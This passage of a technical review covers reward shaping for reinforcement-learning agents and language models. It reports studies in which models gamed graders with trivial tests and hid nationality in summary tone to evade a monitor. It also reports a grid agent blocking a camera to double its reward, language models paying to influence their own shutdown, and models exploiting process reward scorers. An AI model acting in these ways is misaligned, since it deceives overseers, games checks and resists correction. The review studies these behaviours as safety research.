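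The researchers used the negative of the learned distance to the goal as a potential in four standard control tasks. In Mountain Car, agents learned faster and earned more reward within 200,000 steps. Shaping made little difference in the other three tasks, which don't have a single goal state. In the pole-balancing task, for example, they chose an upright pole with the cart in the centre as the goal, but the environment rewards balancing the pole anywhere on the track. The poor choice of goal did no visible harm, as one would expect from potential-based shaping.

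On this map, the distance from A to B is the same as the distance back, which is wrong for a one-way door or a steep slope. According to *Hierarchical Distance Decomposition for Minimum-Action-Distance Estimation* (2026), more recent methods use quasimetrics, which allow the two distances to differ. *TimeRewarder* (2025) learns to estimate the time between two frames of an expert video and rewards an agent for progress on that scale, without needing a record of the expert's actions.

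Hlynsson and Wiskott trained a network to predict the reward from what the agent sees, and used the prediction as a potential for shaping. The shaping clearly helped in a four-room world with random starts and goals, but one version of it slowed learning in a simpler two-room world. In a small room with lava, one of the two learning algorithms did best without shaping. A version that predicted rewards further ahead also gave high values to a corner of the wrong room, which may have drawn agents there.

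### Potentials from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which processes images and text, can provide a potential from a written description of the goal. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show such a model two images from the agent's experience and ask which is closer to the goal. They train a second network on many of these comparisons to score each image. They then convert the score into a potential between 0 and 0.9, just below the goal reward of 1, and set the potential to zero in terminal states.

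Tests of VLM-PBRS covered seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. The vision-language models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, and many of their answers were wrong. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct comparisons | Result compared with no shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Better |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Better |
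| Light switch | 60.4% | Better |
| Button press | 59.4% | Better |
| Window open | 54.7% | Better |
| Door open | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | Slightly better |

Without shaping, many runs never reached the goal by chance, so they received no reward throughout training. With shaping, every run of the button and window tasks approached the best policy within 200,000 steps. In the button task, agents learned faster with shaping than with a hand-designed reward based on the objects' positions. Progress was slower and less reliable in the microwave, burner and light-switch tasks, set in a cluttered kitchen, even though the comparisons there were more accurate.

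The researchers also compared VLM-PBRS with an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, whose learned score they added directly to the task reward. The two did about equally well in the window and microwave tasks, but RL-VLM-F led to worse policies in the button, burner and light-switch tasks. This is good evidence for using an unreliable score as a potential instead of a reward. The score's errors can change which behaviour is best if it is added as a reward, but should only slow the agent down if it is used as a potential.

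To test this further, they replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate and ran the door task 20 times per setting. Agents clearly learned faster once 60% of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, agents started more slowly than without shaping but still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong. None of the seven tasks had an easier goal that could also end the search, so the results show that these potentials help agents find a goal, but not that the potentials would draw an agent away from a goal like N.

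*Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) skips the comparisons and measures how closely each image matches the description of the goal, which takes about 5 milliseconds per image. In a small test with images from successful robot runs, the score rose 72% of the time when a task moved from one stage to the next. Robots trained with this extra reward learned faster and succeeded more often than those trained with hand-designed rewards alone.

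However, the method adds a completion bonus that does not cancel. With the default settings, the agent receives a bonus of at least 0.44 for every step it spends in a state with a score of 0.9. At γ = 0.99, staying there forever would give a discounted return of at least 44. If finishing the task ends the episode and gives less than that, the agent does better by almost finishing and then waiting.

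## Can internal rewards lead a short-sighted agent to a distant goal?

A low discount factor makes learning easier, but it also makes a distant goal nearly worthless to the agent. A designer can get around this by including long-term information in the immediate reward. The agent then doesn't need to look far ahead, because the reward for each step already reflects where that step leads.

### One step at a time with a perfect guide

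Take the corridor with 20 at D, 10 at N and γ = 0.9. Going to D is now best from every cell, even the one beside N. Let V* be the value of each cell under the optimal policy:

| Cell | −2 | −1 | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 10.63 | 11.81 | 13.12 | 14.58 | 16.2 | 18 | 20 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0 takes whichever action gives the largest immediate reward. At the start neither action gives any reward, so it wanders. Suppose the program instead gives it a reward of r + 0.9 × V*(next cell), with V* equal to 0 at both goals. A step right from the start then gives 13.12 and a step left gives 10.63. Beside N, entering the goal gives 10 and turning back gives 10.63. The agent therefore walks to D from anywhere, although it considers only one step at a time.

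Rewarding a short-sighted agent with r + γV*(next state) can lead it to a distant goal in any task, because this sum is the optimal Q-value of the action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof for agents that optimise a single step.

Adding these rewards also requires lowering the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the agent would move back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever, because from cell 4 that is worth about 170, while entering D is worth 20.

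A designer who knew V* would hardly need to train an agent, so the designer will usually have to guess it, and a wrong guess can keep the agent from the distant goal. If the guess for cell 2 is 21 instead of 16.2, the agent steps from cell 2 into cell 3, finds that going back gives more reward than going on, and never reaches D. An error that is the same for every cell and both goals, such as an extra 100, doesn't change any of the agent's choices. But if the designer adds 100 only to the ordinary cells, an agent beside D gets 106.2 for stepping back and 20 for finishing.

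### Mixing a guess with experience

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose how much of the foresight comes from a guess and how much from experience. Their method, HuRL, takes a *heuristic* h, which is a guess at the value of each state, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The agent learns from

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ·E[h(next state)]

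new discount factor = λγ

where E is the average over the states the action might lead to. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on h for everything else. The agent always acts in the unchanged environment, and the program rewrites the reward of each recorded step before the agent learns from it. Over the course of training, λ rises towards 1, so a bad guess gradually loses its influence.

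The agent stuck between cells 2 and 3 needs only a little internal reward to reach D. From cell 3, going back once and then heading for D is worth 18.9 − 4.32λ, while going straight to D is worth 18. When λ is above 0.21, the agent goes straight to D, even though its discount factor is still 0.19.

Cheng and colleagues show that HuRL is potential-based shaping with h as the potential, plus a lower discount factor. Ordinary shaping keeps the original γ, so the algorithm still has to learn long-term consequences that h may already contain.

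Now go back to the original corridor, with 10 at both goals, and build h to favour D. Let h be what each cell would be worth if N did not exist, which is 6.56 at the start, 5.90 one cell to the left and 5.31 beside N. Both goals have an h of 0. At λ = 0.5 the walk to N pays 2.66, 2.39 and 10, and at the new discount factor of 0.45 that comes to 5.76. The table gives the values from the start for other settings:

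| λ | New discount factor | Heading for N | Heading for D | The agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.31 | 6.56 | D |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 5.76 | 6.56 | D |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 6.47 | 6.56 | D |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 6.94 | 6.56 | N |
| 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 6.56 | N |

D's value does not change with λ because h is exact along the route to D. N's value rises with λ because h undervalues the route to N and the agent's own experience corrects the error. N's value overtakes D's at λ ≈ 0.72.

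This h can send the agent to D only while λ stays below 0.72. HuRL as published raises λ to 1, so the agent would end up at N. Cheng and colleagues want this result because they treat any shift away from the original optimum as a fault. A designer who needs the agent at D has to hold λ below 0.72 or raise the reward at D.

### Bias against ease of learning

Cheng and colleagues prove that an agent's shortfall from the best possible return splits into a *bias*, the loss from solving the altered task instead of the original one, and a *regret*, the loss from solving the altered task imperfectly. In the corridor at λ = 0.5, an agent that has finished learning has no regret and a bias of 1.54, the difference in return between going to N and going to D. A lower λ shortens the horizon, so the agent needs less data to reduce its regret, but the bias depends more heavily on h.

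They also bound the bias. If h is within ε of V* in every state, after adding whatever constant fits best, the bias is at most

ε × [(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)]²

At γ = 0.9, the bound allows a bias of 100ε when λ is 0, about 30ε when λ is 0.5 and 3.6ε when λ is 0.9. The bound is loose, since at λ = 1 it still allows a bias of ε even though the agent is then solving the original task and the actual bias is zero.

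The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic *improvable* if, in every state, the best action's reward plus the discounted h of the next state is at least as large as the current state's h. The guess of 21 for cell 2 is too high to meet this condition, because the best move from there gives only 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. A heuristic that equals the value of some real policy is always improvable, as are the cautious estimates that some algorithms make from recorded data. An improvable heuristic removes one of the two sources of bias. Path-finding algorithms such as A* typically use the opposite kind of heuristic, one that is never too pessimistic.

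Even a poor policy can supply a good heuristic. In a ten-cell chain, Cheng and colleagues tried the values of a random policy and those of a short-sighted policy as heuristics. The random policy earned less reward from the start, but its values rose in the right direction along the chain. With λ at 0.5, HuRL found the best policy using these values, but not using the short-sighted policy's values, which rose in the wrong direction.

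The researchers then tested HuRL on simulated robots, with 30 random seeds per method. In the test closest to a distant-goal problem, a robot arm received −1 on every step until its tip reached a target. The heuristic was based on the distance from the tip to the target. HuRL learned the task quickly, while the standard algorithm struggled both with and without potential-based shaping. In four tasks where the robots earned reward continuously, a heuristic learned from earlier runs usually sped up learning, though the gain was minor for one robot and another may have settled on a worse policy. Lowering the discount factor with h set to zero gave no benefit, so the gains came from the information in h. The comparison somewhat favours HuRL because the researchers tuned its λ schedule separately for each task and heuristic.

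### The best reward for a limited agent

HuRL treats short sight as a temporary aid. Some agents are short-sighted permanently, because they can't afford to plan further. In 2009, Singh, Lewis and Barto asked what reward a designer should give such an agent. Their *optimal reward problem* is to find

best internal reward = the R_I that maximises E[designer's return, when the agent learns from R_I]

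The designer keeps the objective fixed and uses it only to score the results. The internal reward is a setting of the agent, like its learning rate, and the best choice depends on the agent's limits.

Suppose the corridor agent plans three steps ahead and the reward at D is 20. At the start, N is within its planning range but D is not, so it goes to N. A one-time bonus of 11 for reaching cell 3 makes it head there instead, because the bonus has a discounted value of 0.81 × 11 = 8.91, which is more than N's 8.1. By the time the agent has collected the bonus, D is within its planning range. An agent that plans five steps ahead would go to D without the bonus.

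The worm-eating task from Sorg and colleagues shows the same pattern. Reaching food there could require planning up to eight steps ahead, and the internal reward helped only agents that planned one to seven steps ahead. At some of these depths, it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the agent walks back and forth between worms that appear in two corners of a small grid. The direct route crosses a dark room of two cells that the agent cannot tell apart, so its model of the room is wrong. When rewarded only for eating, the agent keeps entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues searched for a better mix of rewards, and the best one gave a weight of 0.267 to eating, −0.963 to visiting places the model predicts badly, and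 0.047 to taking rarely tried actions. The negative weight penalizes the agent for entering the room, so it takes the long way round.

| | Worms per step, dark room | Worms per step, windy grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Reward for eating only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best internal reward for the windy grid | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
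| Best possible policy (in the dark room, best that avoids the room) | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In the windy grid, a fan usually blows the agent back if it takes the short route. The reward designed for the dark room worked almost as well in this grid as one designed for it. This is encouraging, although the two grids have the same layout and require the same kind of detour.

Finding such a reward takes a lot of computation. Sorg and colleagues repeatedly simulated the agent with different weights, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes that the exhaustive search in the original work does not scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced the search with a method that gradually adjusts the reward while the agent runs.

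An internal reward can also make a limited learner perform worse. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents needs that they could relieve themselves, and provably capped the total reward for doing so. Solving the task was still the best policy at every setting the researchers checked. But the agents, trained with PPO, relieved their needs and left the task unsolved, and they did worse than agents without the internal reward. Adding a modest penalty for relief fixed the problem.

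### Short sight as a safety measure

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately keep the agent short-sighted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two coordinated steps. For example, an agent might first disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have detected. People may not notice such a plan, so they can't always penalise it.

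MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the incentive for the first step. The agent picks the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval

and no later reward counts. The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. It does the job of h in HuRL with λ fixed at 0. The agent can still reach a distant goal, but only by steps that look promising to the overseer. Disabling a sensor gains it nothing unless the overseer approves of that step in itself.

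The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same step-by-step rewards.

In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told both trained models to act as bad programmers so that training had something to improve.

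The second setting used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewrite. By design, nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Without nationality, the best possible average score was 0.4. The ordinarily trained model beat that score by encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which were more negative for English applicants than for Welsh ones. MONA's score stayed near 0.4.

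The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but that penalty doesn't seem to explain why the model hid the information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid it. A follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, suggests that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality at all.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that blocks the camera first can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. The released results for agents trained with PPO show a large difference:

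| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |

MONA also corrected an agent that had already learned to block the camera, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

The grid was small enough that the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, optimising one step ahead was enough. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it returned to the camera trick if the horizon was too long. It still did what the researchers wanted over a range of intermediate horizons.

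### What MONA gives up

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan task, the researchers tried basing it on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that swayed the copy, and the decisions again depended on nationality. Basing approval on a very accurate forecast of the outcome would cause a similar problem, because an action that sets up a successful hack would get a good forecast.

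Relying on an overseer's approval limits what the agent can achieve. If the approval comes from the value function of an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, but it will rarely learn a good plan that the overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have found it. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. In 2025 the researchers advised against using it for the systems of the time, whose hacks people could still detect and correct.

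Human approval is slow and expensive to collect, so a practical version would need a learned model of it. Heath (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. The best run had no camera-blocking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings were run only once. Because the agent could barely push a box, it had little chance to cheat, so the lack of camera-blocking is almost no evidence of safety. Heath also confirmed the original PPO result, but used the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so this is weaker evidence than a replication. The work did not cover the two language-model tasks.

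### Agents that do not care how long an episode lasts

MONA changes how far ahead an agent looks. A different proposal lets the agent plan ahead but aims to remove any preference about when the episode ends, because an agent that gets more reward in longer episodes has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Suppose the corridor has a reward of 20 at D, and episodes can last either three steps or five. The agent can reach only N in three steps, but it can reach either N or D in five. An agent trained this way prefers a five-step trip to D over a five-step trip to N, but has no preference between a five-step trip to D and a three-step trip to N.

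To train this, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced DReST, a reward that is lower when the agent keeps choosing the same episode length. A simplified version scores each episode against the best result possible in its length, so a direct walk to either goal scores 1. In a series of ten episodes, it multiplies each score by 0.9 for every earlier episode of the same length. Ten trips to D score 6.51 in total, while five trips to each goal score 8.19. An agent that can't tell which episodes came before can do well by tossing a coin to choose a goal, which scores 8.03 on average.

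In the first experiments, simple agents in grids learned to choose episode lengths at random and to pursue their goals well within each length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They measured usefulness as how well an agent does given the length of the episode. The neural-network agents scored 11% or 18% higher on this measure than agents with a conventional reward, depending on the algorithm.

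They also put the language models in an unfamiliar situation, where a model could pay to influence when it would be shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where that was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

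The first row better shows what a model would do if it picked its actions at random according to these probabilities. Qwen would still give something up to influence its shutdown almost a third of the time, although the second row looks like a near-complete success.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make agents perform worse. The gains in usefulness don't answer this objection, because they compare results within each length and ignore the return lost by choosing a worse length. In the corridor with 20 at D, an agent that tosses a coin between the two lengths has an average return of 10.61, while one that always goes to D gets 13.12. Indifference to length therefore lowers the agent's return by 19% and sends it to the near goal half the time.

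## Does reward shaping keep language models on course in long tasks?

A language model may write thousands of words before anyone can tell whether it has done its task. Its state is the text so far, including anything its tools have returned. Its actions are the pieces of text it adds, which can be as small as one token (a word or part of a word). The episode ends when the model stops writing or reaches a length limit. The distant goal is a correct final result, and the near goals are points where the model could stop too soon, such as a half-finished job or an answer that only looks right.

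*ProCredit* gives the example of a request to move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the other alarms. In one attempt, the agent reads the list of alarms and reports that the job is done. In another, it moves the alarm and switches off one of the other two. Both attempts fail, so both receive no reward, although the second comes much closer.

Most training of this kind uses γ = 1 and gives no reward for a wrong result, so the correct result is already the best goal. The model still has to find it, as in the corridor with 20 at D. But an added reward can change which goal is best if the model can collect it and then stop early.

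### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result, and is typically 1 if a checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. A *process reward* scores the steps along the way, such as the lines of a proof or the turns in which the model calls a tool. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever a checker exists, but they don't show which step caused a success or failure. Process rewards give more feedback but are harder to collect.

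Many of these studies train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets an *advantage*:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Even in a successful attempt, useless steps get as much credit as good ones.

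### From a chance of success to a reward

Suppose a proof takes five steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and it can't repair a wrong step. Its chance of success rises with every correct step:

| Correct steps so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

If this chance is the potential and γ = 1, each step's reward is the change in the chance. A correct first step earns about 0.07. If the third step is wrong, the chance falls from 0.73 to 0 and that step earns −0.73. A complete proof earns 0.41 in total and a failed one −0.59. These totals differ by 1, as they do with the outcome reward, but the penalty now comes at the step that caused the failure.

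These rewards average zero when the model works as usual. For example, the first step earns 0.066 nine times out of ten and −0.59 otherwise, which averages to zero. The model's average reward rises above zero only if it takes better steps than usual.

Strictly, the invariance theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. Here the final potential is 1 for a complete proof and 0 for a failed one. This amounts to adding the outcome reward a second time, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

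Text also differs from a corridor in that it only grows, so the model never returns to an earlier state and no two routes lead to the same one. This makes the theorem less reassuring, because any reward that depends only on the text so far is then a difference of potentials. The designer can define the potential as the total reward collected up to that point, so even a reward for writing "therefore" has the right form. Whether the reward misleads the model depends on the potential at the end of the text. If that potential is neither constant nor tied to the true outcome, the model can earn more reward by ending with a wrong result.

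### Paying for useful tool calls

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, trained a model to answer questions about images. The model can write code that crops or enlarges part of an image, which may reveal a detail or mislead it. The training program asks for an answer just before the tool call, and again after the model has seen the result and reasoned about it. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The reward for the call is

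Δ = score after the call − score before the call

A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 2, and one that does the reverse earns −2. The score acts as the potential, and no second model has to judge the call.

The two answers also determine which parts of the attempt receive credit or blame for the final answer:

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Parts that receive credit or blame |
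|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The whole attempt |
| Right | Wrong | The call and everything after it |
| Right | Right | Only the reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | Only the reasoning before the call |

The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best of eight similar tool-using models. Those models had different training data, so the reward explains only part of the gap.

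Tests with parts of the method removed are more informative. On five of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 72.0%, compared with 70.0% when credit was always shared across the whole attempt and 67.5% when the reward was the sum of the two scores instead of their difference. The model can raise the sum, but not the difference, by writing its answer into its reasoning early, because both probes will then copy it. These tests don't include a final accuracy for ordinary GRPO, so it is hard to say how much the method adds to an outcome reward. Almost all attempts used a single tool call, so the results are also limited as evidence about long tasks.

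The difference leaves another loophole. A model that answers wrongly before the call and correctly after it earns 2, while one that answers correctly both times earns 0. Complete potential-based shaping would also penalise the model for lowering its score before the call, but TACO has no reward for that part of the task.

### Checking a proof step by step

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used the proof checker Lean to score individual steps. The model writes a whole proof as a series of *tactics*, commands that each carry out one step. Lean then reports whether the proof is valid and where any errors are. The scores are:

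- 1 for every tactic in a valid proof
- −0.05 for a tactic before the first error in a failed proof
- −0.1 for the tactic with the first error and every tactic after it

The program subtracts the group's success rate from each score, then adds the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic. If one of four attempts succeeds, the three scores become 0.75, −0.30 and −0.35, so training discourages a sound step in a failed proof (−0.30) almost as much as an error (−0.35).

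Kim and Yun trained two models on 10,000 problems and compared this method with GRPO on the outcome alone. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved within 64 attempts:

| Model and test | Before training | Outcome only | Outcome and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
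| DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

With 32 attempts, the tactic scores added 0.8 to 1.4 points. These gains are small, and some are about the size of the reported variation. For STP-Lean with 64 attempts, tactic scores without the outcome reward did worse than the outcome reward alone on both tests.

One failed proof shows that the method can miss useless steps. Given a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model applied the assumption to nine pairs of numbers and then called a procedure that can't handle this kind of problem. The nine applications were useless but valid, so Lean flagged only the last step. In the corridor, this would be like checking that the agent hasn't walked into a wall, but not whether it is closer to D.

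Kim and Yun relate their scores to an ideal potential, the chance that the proof so far can still lead to a valid one. They also show that the scores of any single attempt can be written as potential differences. But a true potential has only one value for the starting state, and these scores would require a different value for each attempt. A valid proof of five tactics has a total score of 5, which requires a starting potential of −5. A failed proof with three sound tactics and two later ones totals −0.35, which requires a starting potential of 0.35. Kim and Yun offer the theory as motivation and disclaim any formal guarantee of optimality. Feng and colleagues likewise call the theory a "soundness argument" for their method.

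### Where the guarantee breaks down

Potentials cancel whether or not they are accurate, so an inaccurate estimate is not a problem in itself. A problem arises when training the model also changes the estimate, as in TACO, where the model's own answers set the potential. *Length Value Model* (2026), which describes a potential based on predicted answer length, recommends a fixed estimator for this reason.

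Some methods reward turns without checking whether the final answer is correct. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) groups the model's final answers across attempts by meaning and rewards a turn if it increases support for the answer that attempt eventually gives. If the model usually makes the same mistake, this reward could reinforce it.

Applying the bonus to whole attempts creates a second difficulty. Correct potential-based shaping adds the same total to every attempt at a task, and GRPO removes that total when it subtracts the group average. Shaping can therefore change how attempts compare only if the potential is nonzero when an attempt ends.

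ProCredit keeps such a potential by design. It runs the task's acceptance checks after every turn and multiplies the share passed by 0.5. A failed attempt that passes 80% of the checks earns 0.4, while a success earns 1.5. Success always earns more than failure, so a policy that always succeeds remains the best. But partial credit can change the ranking of less reliable policies. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise passes no checks averages 0.9, which is less than the 0.975 averaged by a policy that succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise passes 90% of the checks.

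In ProCredit's tests on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks across several applications, adding partial credit to whole attempts did not reliably help. The smallest model completed 65.4% of the tasks with it and 66.3% with ordinary GRPO. Also crediting each turn for the progress still to come raised that model's completion rate to 71.5%.

The third difficulty is that dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in shaping reward. Suppose all four attempts at a task fail and their shaping rewards are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so a difference of 0.03 has an effect comparable to that of a success. Making the shaping rewards ten times smaller does not change the advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor.

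Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that rewarding language models for improving their predictions can ruin training. The models predicted what they would observe after each action and earned 0.1 times the change in accuracy. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, these rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, while completing the task earned 10. All eleven runs that kept this reward and the usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

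Lowering the extra reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.01 did not help, but removing the normalising division brought performance back to the level of training without that reward. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reviews other fixes, such as skipping groups where every attempt fails or shaping only correct answers. Wang found that skipping those groups only partly fixed the problem. TACO limits the problem by applying its weight of 0.15 after the division, so the division can't cancel it.

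Magnifying small differences can also be useful. When every attempt fails, ProCredit magnifies differences in how much of the task the model has completed. Wang instead magnified differences in how predictable the surroundings were, and a model can make its surroundings predictable by doing nothing useful.

### Shorter answers or less persistence?

For a language model, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks distant rewards much more when it applies to each token than when it applies to each turn. At γ = 0.99, a reward 20 turns away keeps 82% of its value, while a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps 0.004%.

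*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested discounting per token on a model with 8 billion parameters. With the other settings fixed, these were its accuracies in percent:

| γ for correctness | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.999 | 55.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 50.4% on MATH-500, so training with γ = 0.99 made it worse. The trained model also dropped approaches sooner and switched to new ones more often. The researchers suggest that too little of the reward reached the early steps that lead to a correct answer. But a lower γ worked well for a penalty on repeated phrases, because the tokens responsible are close to the penalty.

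The milder discounting in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* avoided this damage. Qwen2.5 7B used 22% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. Llama 3 8B used 13% fewer. The researchers chose the γ that gave the shortest answers without lowering training accuracy, so the results show that a suitable γ existed for these tasks, but not that any γ below 1 is safe. In a separate test with a smaller model, lower values of γ shortened answers further but could reduce accuracy.

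*GEM* (2025) applied γ to turns in a game where the model guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns whether the target is higher or lower. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns, close to the number needed for binary search, which halves the range with each guess. Finishing quickly and playing well require the same strategy in this game, but they may not in longer tasks. *Back to the Definition* (2026) found that raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 improved results from 76.3 to 81.0 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 95.6 to 96.9 on ALFWorld.

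Discounting lowered ProCredit's accuracy at all three model sizes. A competing method, GiGPO, used the same progress rewards with γ = 0.95, and its largest model completed 57.0% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 78.7% for ProCredit. The methods differ in other ways, but the paper attributes GiGPO's poor result to its discount factor. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the gains from training come mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, rather than from consistently better single steps. A strong incentive to finish early, which discounting can create, could remove the turns in which a model would correct itself.

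GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, so it can't discount step by step, but a program can still reduce the reward of a whole attempt according to its length. GEM's description of discounting as incompatible with GRPO is therefore consistent with the maths experiments, which used both.

Because of the normalisation, standard GRPO favours short answers about equally strongly at γ = 0.999 and γ = 0.9999 on tasks the model always gets right. For example, if four correct answers are 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens long, the shortest gets an advantage of 1.39 at γ = 0.999 and 1.35 at γ = 0.9999. The choice of γ matters more when some attempts fail.

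A designer could instead penalize each token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this is riskier, because the penalties can create strong local optima and add up to more than the reward for a correct answer. It also warns that discounting can reduce accuracy if the reasoning must extend beyond the effective horizon.

### Which rewards do models exploit more?

The worst results come from *process reward models*, neural networks trained to score reasoning steps. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained language models using only these scores as the reward. The scores became nearly perfect while accuracy stagnated, and about 43% of the gain in reward came from changes in style. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a language model trained with a standard scorer learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that received high scores. A model trained with a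 scorer that had learned without human step labels began exploiting it much later.

Models exploit rewards for final results too. In the maths experiments with different discount factors, wrong answers received a smaller penalty if they were longer, and with enough training the model used repetition to lengthen its reasoning on hard problems. An outcome reward is also the same whether the model derived the answer or guessed it and then checked it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training on final answers encourages this shortcut, but has not tested this with a controlled training experiment.

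These studies measure different things, so their exploitation rates aren't comparable. Reviews also disagree about which rewards are harder to exploit. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the hardest to exploit because they rely on verified answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates process rewards as harder to exploit and argues that they inherit the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

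The second argument holds only if the model receives changes in a score and the potential at the end is harmless. If the model instead receives the full score for each step, ten steps rated 0.9 total 9 and twenty total 18, so it gains by adding steps. The evidence so far suggests that the source of a score matters more than how often the model receives it. A model can learn to write invalid steps that a neural network scores highly, but the proof checker Lean will reject them.

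### Are process rewards worth the cost?

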